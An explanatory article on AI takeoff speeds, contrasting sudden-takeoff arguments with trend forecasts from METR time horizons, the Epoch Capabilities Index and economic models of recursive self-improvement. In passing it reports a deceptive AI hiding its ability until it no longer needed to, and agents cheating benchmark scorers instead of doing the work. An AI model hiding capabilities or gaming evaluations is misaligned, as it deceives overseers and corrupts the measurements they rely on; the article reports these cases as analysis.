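# Sudden-takeoff arguments and trend-based forecasts of near-term AI capability

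## The two kinds of forecast and where they part

Researchers who expect artificial intelligence to overtake human intellect disagree about what the years beforehand will look like. Some expect ordinary progress followed by a sudden break. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long held this view, has summed it up as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply". He also believes that superintelligent machines would probably kill everyone, but that is a separate claim from whether progress will break suddenly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects growth to stay smooth even when it becomes enormous.

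A trend-based forecast fits a curve to past measurements, such as benchmark scores, and extends it. A sudden-takeoff forecast rests on an argument about mechanism: past some level of ability, AI starts to have effects that slightly weaker systems did not have even in part, so measurements from before that point are little help in predicting what follows. The two camps disagree about how the trends end, but their forecasts for the next year need not differ much. Yudkowsky wrote that he and Christiano were both liable to predict the near term "by extrapolating straight lines while those are available".

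### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about the full range of human intellectual work, though definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Expert surveys often use the stricter term high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform humans at every task. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

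Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, or to the explosive growth superintelligence would bring. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives his scale as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. Christiano and many later writers instead sort takeoffs by what happens before the period of fastest change. They call a takeoff fast, or sudden, if AI short of AGI has changed the world little by then, and slow, or gradual, if it has already transformed the economy. A gradual takeoff in this sense can take only a few years.

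The terms "slow" and "fast" takeoff have caused a lot of confusion. Matthew Barnett listed competing definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) because when he asked people who argued for either one to be precise, they often meant something quite different from what he had assumed. A later post, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, proposes replacing the terms with "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard".

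A hockey stick is a curve that stays flat or rises gently for a long time and then turns steeply upward. The shape alone does not show whether the trend changed, because any exponential looks like a hockey stick on an ordinary axis if enough of it is plotted. The quantity still multiplies by the same factor every year and makes a straight line on a logarithmic axis. A discontinuity is a jump well above what the earlier trend of a stated measure predicted, so a steep but smooth curve does not count as one.

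The words "of a stated measure" matter because the same history can be smooth on one measure and abrupt on another. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about an improved benchmark score, and when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The underlying rate stays the same throughout, but nobody living through it has a graph of the right measure. Yudkowsky accepts that this can happen, and also believes that the underlying ability itself can jump.

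### Three curves with one beginning

Three curves with made-up numbers illustrate how the forecasts differ. In each, a measure of AI capability stands at 1 today and doubles in the coming year. On a steady exponential, it keeps doubling every year. On a smoothly accelerating (superexponential) curve, each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before. On the third curve, the measure doubles every year for seven years, then jumps a thousandfold during the eighth.

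| Years from now | Steady | Accelerating | Steady, then a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.3 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 96 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | about 40,000 | 128,000 |

After two years the accelerating curve is about 8% above the steady one, and by the eighth year it is about 150 times as high. (The doubling times in this example add up to ten years, so the formula gives an infinite value at year ten. No real quantity becomes infinite, so anyone forecasting with such a curve has to explain what slows it down.) The curve with the jump matches the steady one exactly until the jump, so no data from before then, however good, can distinguish the two. If the measure is economic output, the early part of the curve with the jump would look almost flat.

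Christiano expects progress to follow the accelerating curve. In his conversation with Yudkowsky (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he supposes that AI at some point doubles the speed of AI research, and that the next doubling might then take six months and the one after it three. This is gradual only in the sense that each stage follows a slightly weaker one, so comparing it to the spread of electricity would misrepresent his view.

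### Christiano's test and the objection to it

Christiano (2018) defined the gradual view precisely in *Takeoff speeds*. He called a takeoff slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling starts. He expected an eight-year doubling to precede a two-year doubling in the same way. If the intervals could overlap, every takeoff would count as slow, because any one-year doubling would lie inside a four-year doubling.

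World output now doubles about every 25 years, by Alexander's figure, which is growth of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year. Christiano was therefore predicting a period of growth far outside modern experience, and predicting that it would come first. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already be worth an enormous amount. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

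Yudkowsky rejected this picture entirely. He mainly expected output to keep growing at about 5% a year until the world ended within seconds, with no phase of 30% or 3,000% growth in between. At 5% a year, output takes about fourteen years to double, so such a world fails Christiano's test. It might fail even if AI had been improving steadily, because Yudkowsky thinks that regulation and slow institutions decide how much of a new technology reaches the economy. He gave the example of vaccines. Researchers can already design one in a day, and most of the remaining delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that designs one in an hour adds little to output. An AI able to act without anyone's permission would not face that delay. Alexander's account gives another reason, which is that a deceptive AI might hide its ability until it no longer needed to.

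Christiano replied by listing things that better AI could help make, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and power lines. He granted that some governments might obstruct this, but thought it improbable that all of them would. Yudkowsky answered that the whole developed world already rejects open borders, so there is a precedent for near-uniform refusal of a profitable change. Neither example settles how governments would treat a technology that also offers military and commercial advantage. The exchange does show that the test mixes how AI improves with how readily the economy adopts it. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues in general terms that forecasters overrate world output as a measure of either.

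Even with no regulation in the way, gradual progress can fail the test, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out: AI may remain a tiny part of the economy until shortly before it becomes the largest part. A reply beneath that post, evidently Christiano's, works out where the boundary lies. Treat AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Set human output at 1 and hold it constant, let AI output be *a*, and let AI output multiply by *g* each year. The first one-year doubling begins when

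1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), which gives *a* = 1/(*g* − 2).

If AI output triples every year, *a* is 1, so the one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as all humans together. Four years earlier it produced 1/81 as much, so total output has grown from 1.01 to 2. That is slightly less than a doubling, but ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, and this case narrowly passes the test. If AI output grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as humans. No four-year doubling has happened by then, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output follows a smooth exponential in both cases.

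Real economies depart from the formula in both directions. People and AI systems may produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone, and new factories and computers take time to build. Both factors favour a slow result. AI companies may also put much of their AI labour into further AI research, which favours a fast one because it speeds up the technology before the effect shows in general output. After weighing these factors, the reply's writer raised his chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Almost all of that probability lay in scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast. He gave less than 10% to the leap past intermediate stages that Yudkowsky expects. A forecaster who predicts a "fast takeoff" under this test may therefore still expect the technology to improve gradually, so readers need to check which meaning of "fast" is intended.

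### Timelines, takeoff and diffusion

People often conflate three questions: when AGI will arrive (the timeline), how fast capability will rise around and after that point (the takeoff), and how fast AI will spread through the economy (diffusion). Sarma and colleagues treat the speed of capability gain and the speed of diffusion as separate sources of disagreement among experts.

The difference can be large. In the survey of AI researchers that they cite, carried out in 2023, the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour, which requires deployment as well as ability, was 2116. Wording may account for some of the gap, since the way a question is framed can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even under one definition. It can hardly account for all 69. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text, and the researchers directed,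 checked and revised it.)

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined takeoff by what AI could do, regardless of how widely it was adopted. He measured it as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, he estimated a 50% chance that this would take less than three years.

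A short timeline is compatible with a gradual takeoff, and a long timeline with a sudden one. AGI might be three years away, with new systems every few months that can do a noticeably larger share of office and research work. Or forty years of modest tools might be followed by a machine that goes from human level to superintelligence in a week. Evidence that AGI is near, or that progress is slow, therefore does not by itself favour either view of takeoff.

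Christiano went further and argued that slow takeoff means more impact sooner, because weaker AI would change the world before superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky thought this misleading. It holds if the date at which superintelligence becomes reachable is fixed, but people who expect a gradual takeoff have usually placed that date later too. Measured from 2021, they therefore expected large impacts later than he did.

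Short timelines are a problem for the output test, because a four-year doubling takes four years and requires firms to adopt the technology in that time. Yudkowsky asked what would follow if things felt crazy in the AI field in 2025 and the world ended less than four years later. Christiano answered that his prediction would have been wrong if a transformation on the scale of a Dyson sphere (a structure built around a star to capture its energy) arrived as early as 2025. He had assumed that investment would have time to grow into the trillions.

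### How the debate developed

The idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence predates the debate over what form that growth would take. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. He argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report on how such growth might work, opens by quoting Good's argument.

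In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, which they called "foom". Hanson expected the change to take decades, with many inventors building on each other's work as they had in the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years. Hanson also expected the first such AIs to be uploaded human brains, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced faster than brain uploading. The two debated live in 2011, and a 2013 book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the material.

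Christiano took up the gradualist side in a February 2018 essay, with machine learning in mind rather than Hanson's uploaded brains. In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on the essay. The two then argued for hours in an online chat, partly to find a near-term prediction they disagreed on enough to bet. They published the transcripts that year.

Some people conclude from the sudden-takeoff view that the ranking of today's AI models on a benchmark or leaderboard hardly matters, because the decisive step is still to come and a lead among the models before it will count for little. Forecasters who work from trends object that this view allows almost any course of events before the takeoff, so nothing observed before then can count as evidence for or against it.

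## How trend-based forecasts are made

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that AI benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. By then, the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer measure further improvement. A forecaster who wants to plot a longer trend therefore needs a scale that can measure both the weak models of 2019 and the strong ones of 2026. Two such scales recur throughout this debate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Epoch combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number.

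### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure with a set of 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. A program can score every task without human judgement.

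The researchers then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of experience on average and made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had timed. Each AI model, equipped with tools for running code, attempted each task about eight times. An attempt counted as a success if it reached a threshold based on human performance.

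Models fail more often on longer tasks, and a logistic curve describes the decline. For each model, the researchers fitted

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *h* and β are estimated by fitting the curve to the data. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86 if the logarithms are natural. With that slope, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon has an 80% chance of success on a 24-minute task, 64% on a one-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour task.

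A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work rather than the time an AI agent spends on it, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among two-hour tasks, so an agent with this horizon does not have a 50% chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation keeps its current estimates, gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

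The human times used for comparison also come from people new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the code's maintainers. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

Finally, to turn the measurements into a forecast, the researchers plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. On this line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The line runs from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds in 2019, to OpenAI's o3, with 110 minutes in 2025. METR prefers this exponential because linear and hyperbolic curves fitted the data up to March 2025 much less well. An S-shaped curve that eventually levels off would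 be hard to fit because its early part looks like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

METR has more confidence in the slope than in any single model's horizon. If the chosen tasks suit AI unusually well, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope stays the same. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, the error would be 3.3 doublings, which would shift a forecast by a little under two years. Kwa and colleagues extended their line to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

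### How the choice of window drives the forecast

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates, called Time Horizon 1.1, based on a larger set of 228 tasks. The doubling time was 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Most later estimates are about four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, gives the four-month figure for METR's original chart, but that figure is close to the rate since 2023 and much faster than the rate METR first published.

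In January, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The table extends that estimate at each of the four rates.

| Basis for the rate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | 37 hours | 254 hours |
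| Later readings | 4 months | 8× | 43 hours | 341 hours |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 17× | 91 hours | about 1,570 hours |

After two years, the slowest rate gives a time horizon of less than two working weeks, and the fastest gives more than nine working months. The forecast date for a one-month horizon is about July 2028 at the slowest rate and about February 2027 at the fastest. All of these forecasts extrapolate METR's measurements, so a date attributed to "the METR trend" depends on which years of data were used.

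The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of about four. That is nearly as large as the gap between the fastest and slowest forecasts after one year. But the uncertainty in the starting point stays the same size over time, while the gap between the forecasts grows to a factor of 22 after two years. A trend fitted to a shorter window picks up a real change of pace sooner, but it rests on fewer models, so one unusual release can change the estimated trend a lot.

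The measured trend depends on the choice of tasks as well as the choice of years. For its January revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower early estimates and higher late ones make the trend steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 with largely the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. The 196-day doubling time for the whole period barely changed, but METR had not retested the models from before 2023 and carried over their old values.

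Using a different benchmark can change the slope even more. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from public software projects, they found a doubling time of around 70 days. On their own tasks, the doubling time was 143 days for models from 2024. They suspected that the difference came from SWE-bench's time estimates, which may have understated how long the easier problems take someone new to the project.

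### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Timing humans on tasks is expensive and suits some kinds of work better than others. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't require it. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the index combines 41 benchmarks by using models tested on more than one of them. Suppose one model scores 80% on an old test and 30% on a new one. The gap shows how much harder the new test is, so Epoch can compare a 2023 model tested only on the old one with a 2026 model tested only on the new one. In practice, Epoch fits thousands of such comparisons at once.

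The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* will look familiar:

expected score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)).

*C* is the model's capability, which is its ECI score, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. METR's formula has the same form, with difficulty defined as the logarithm of the time humans take to do a task, while Epoch infers difficulty from the models' benchmark scores. Both formulas are based on item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch does not use release dates in the fit, so a steady rise in ECI scores over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

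The units of Epoch's scale are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two values fix the scale for every other score. The effect of one extra point on a model's results depends on the benchmark. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty on Epoch's scale but different slopes, so a model needs about 13 more points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

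*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the scores to make simple forecasts and detect sudden accelerations. Epoch has since reported one acceleration. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly eight points a year. The faster rate has held, and in September 2026 Epoch put it at 14 points a year over the previous two years. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, a gain of about 15 points a year. At that rate, the leading models would cross the 13-point range on ARC-AGI in less than a year and the 35-point range on WeirdML in a little over two, which is consistent with how quickly benchmarks saturate.

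The modelling assumptions determine the spacing of scores on this scale, so a straight line does not show that AI's underlying capability is improving by equal amounts. The post *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A forecaster can reasonably predict next year's ECI from the line, but needs a further argument to predict what a model with that score could do in a laboratory or an office.

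The slope also depends on which models the forecaster can see. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate on the company's own version of the index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's previous estimate was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate.

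METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Either would exaggerate the speed-up. METR also disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check the estimate.

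### What a rank measures

Both trends track the best score any model has achieved by each date. A leaderboard rank shows which models are ahead of which others on a given set of tasks at a given moment. This helps companies choose a model to buy and helps observers follow the competition between developers, but it doesn't show how far apart the models are or how fast they are all improving. If every model gained 15 points in a year, the ranking would not change.

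The leading models' scores are often close. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an analysis for Epoch, GPT-6 Astra leads with 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. At 15 points a year, a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress. The ranking also changes with the subject. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics benchmarks, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch calculates these subject scores by keeping the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index and recalculating each model's capability from its scores in one field.

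Leaderboards can rank different models first in the same month. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, although Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, judged the model poor at software engineering.

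METR (2026) wrote in a January note on the limits of time horizons that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% or 20% above the previous best. With a doubling time of four months, a 10% longer horizon amounts to about two and a half weeks of progress, and the difference is far smaller than the error bars on either model. A forecaster can therefore predict the trend correctly without predicting which model will lead next, or vice versa.

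### Where the measurements run out

METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find the task length at which it fails half the time. By 2026 it had too few. The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Every one-year forecast in the table above, from 19 hours to 91, lies beyond that limit, so the tasks that produced the competing trends could not have shown which trend was right.

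METR has responded with new tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the next update, came out in November; its full title also describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and Newsroom America reports that some of the progress still follows an exponential. Results were worse where the work called for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks help with the lack of hard tasks, but open-ended work usually can't be scored automatically, and human judges are slower and less consistent than a program.

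The human times are also less certain for long tasks. METR (2026) found in March that noise in the recorded times probably inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. One correction would cut these horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. METR also averages only the successful human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

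ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, which supports METR's greater confidence in the slope. One possible bias, still untested, is that METR gave its harder tasks to its more skilled people. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are, the horizons of recent models would come out too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

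Equal steps in task length may also be unequal steps in difficulty. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both multiply the horizon by ten. METR's January table lists GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60, so the leading models passed through this range between 2023 and early 2025. Some of the rapid growth since 2023 may come from the small rise in difficulty across that range and not from faster progress in AI.

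An agent may also cheat, reaching the required score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR uses both software and human reviewers to find such runs and rescore them. The rule for scoring them can greatly change the estimated horizon. In an invented example, a model attempts 16-hour tasks ten times, succeeds honestly in four runs, cheats in three and fails in three. Its success rate is 70% if the cheating runs count as successes, 40% if they count as failures and 57% if METR drops them. With the slope of 0.86 from earlier, those rates imply horizons of about 43, 10 and 22 hours. The gap between the lowest and highest horizons comes entirely from the scoring rule and equals about fourteen months of growth on METR's original trend.

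The measurements also cover a narrow part of human work. In METR's January note, horizons for mathematics are close to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those in a changing environment or with limited resources. But models improved on these tasks at a similar pace, so their lower performance did not by itself undermine the trend.

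Companies have begun to publish figures from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's two figures crosses 50% at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The task length at which the agents succeed half the time therefore doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's recent rates, but it started much lower than METR's software tasks would suggest.

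In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that extrapolations of METR's chart badly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly than those extrapolations predict. The same two curves support his claim about 80% success, crossing that level at about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. These figures are rough because both points lie well outside the range of the data. But if they are even approximately right, the agents became much better at sometimes finishing long tasks and barely better at reliably finishing short ones, and a forecaster who follows only the 50% line would miss this difference.

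A model can score high on the ECI and still do unreliable work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's operations. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

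## How AI that does AI research could speed up AI progress

AI companies use their current models to write code, run experiments and look for better ways to train the next ones. If the next models do this work better, research speeds up, and the models after those arrive sooner or are a bigger improvement. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is a small working example. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes it as a coding agent for improving algorithms, including those used to train the models it runs on.

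Good's intelligence explosion is the same loop carried much further. He thought it would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines than people can. Economists have since modeled the loop mathematically and found that an explosion doesn't necessarily follow. Each improvement makes AI a better researcher, but it also uses up one of the easier discoveries and leaves harder ones. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

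The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), but people use the term in very different ways. Two researchers found, in a July 2026 note for METR, that some writers apply it to any feedback in which models help build better models, others only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and others only to AI that improves itself without human help. Most of the modelling concerns a more precise idea, the software intelligence explosion, in which AI-run research keeps accelerating AI progress even with a fixed stock of computing hardware.

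### The condition for acceleration

Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much work a given amount of computing power can do with it, and let *R* be the research effort that goes into improving it. Models of the loop borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of *A* = *k* · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β), where *k* is a constant.

The exponent λ describes how much faster progress goes when research effort rises. At λ = 1, twice the effort would give twice the speed. Researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so λ is usually lower. The exponent β, which is unrelated to the β in METR's formula, describes how much harder the next improvement gets as the software gets better. For example, AI researchers can remove the duplicated text from their training data only once, and then they have to find a different improvement.

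If a fixed number of people do the research, *R* stays constant while *A* rises, so growth slows down. Industries from farming to semiconductors have had to keep adding researchers just to maintain a steady pace. AI could change this because better software also supplies more researchers. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* in the equation gives

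growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ−β).

Growth therefore speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, so growth speeds up only if *r* exceeds 1.

If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, *r* is 1.2. Every doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. If λ is 0.4 instead, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% more time. The table shows four cases over ten doublings, which multiply *A* by about a thousand. The first doubling takes one year in each case.

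| λ (with β = 0.5) | *r* | Time for ten doublings | Length of the eleventh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 13.9 years | 2 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 years | 1 year |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 7.5 years | 6 months |
| 1 | 2 | 3.3 years | 11 days |

If *r* is slightly above 1, progress will accelerate, but that by itself is no reason to expect the acceleration to be sudden. With *r* at 1.2, the pace of progress takes seven and a half years to double. With *r* at 2, the curve becomes extremely steep within four years, but *A* still passes through every intermediate value. A jump would need a cause that isn't in the equation, such as a new idea that makes AI much better in a single step.

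The equation also describes growth in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence. The Oxford researcher Ord (2026) calls this a labour explosion in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Computing power and the tasks left to people

AI systems that do AI research need chips to run their experiments as well as to think. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If a company ran a thousand times as many AI researchers without buying more chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to test their ideas. But good researchers might learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments.

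Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. At zero, research needs labour and computing power in fixed proportions, so more labour alone adds nothing. Above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Their estimates range from fixed proportions to easy substitution, depending on how they set up the model. The Cunningham paper, which they both later worked on, calls these findings inconclusive. A company could get a better answer by giving its research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, but the experiment would be expensive.

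Fixed hardware could also limit what better software achieves. Some improvements help mainly in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues model an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the computing power available for training. Past that level, further algorithmic improvements would not make the next model more capable until the company had more chips.

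A further limit comes from the research tasks that AI cannot yet do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out how much they matter. Suppose AI can do a share α of research tasks, and AI labour for those tasks is unlimited. Research output is then at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the human staff could produce alone, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If research needs every task in fixed proportion (σ = 0), automating half the tasks at most doubles output and automating 90% raises it at most tenfold. With Tadepalli's preferred value, σ = 0.61, the limits are about 6 times and 370 times. A statement that AI does 90% of the research therefore says little about the speed-up until somebody knows how much the last 10% holds back the rest.

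Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development much more than others, which could produce short bursts of progress. For example, if the low-level code that runs a model on its chips already reaches half of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. A company that makes this improvement would progress quickly until the remaining parts of development became the bottleneck.

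### Retraining time and the shape of the curve

In Jones's equation, every improvement helps with research immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new model before the model can work on its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and argues that it determines how explosive the growth can be.

When *r* exceeds 1, the equation makes *A* infinite at a definite date, as the accelerating curve did earlier. Ord shows that this doesn't happen if each generation takes some minimum time, because only a finite number of generations then fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but for *A* to reach infinity by a fixed date, the generation time would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough.

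Ord discusses a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI systems take over the design of computer chips, and each generation of chips doubles the speed at which those systems work. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings happen within four years. If no generation can take less than a month, the first five doublings take just under four years, and from then on there is one every month. This limit rules out infinite growth, but computing speed would still grow exponentially, by a factor of about 4,000 every year.

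The ways AI can improve AI differ greatly in how long each round of improvement takes. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades to develop, and a better way of training models might take months. An agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

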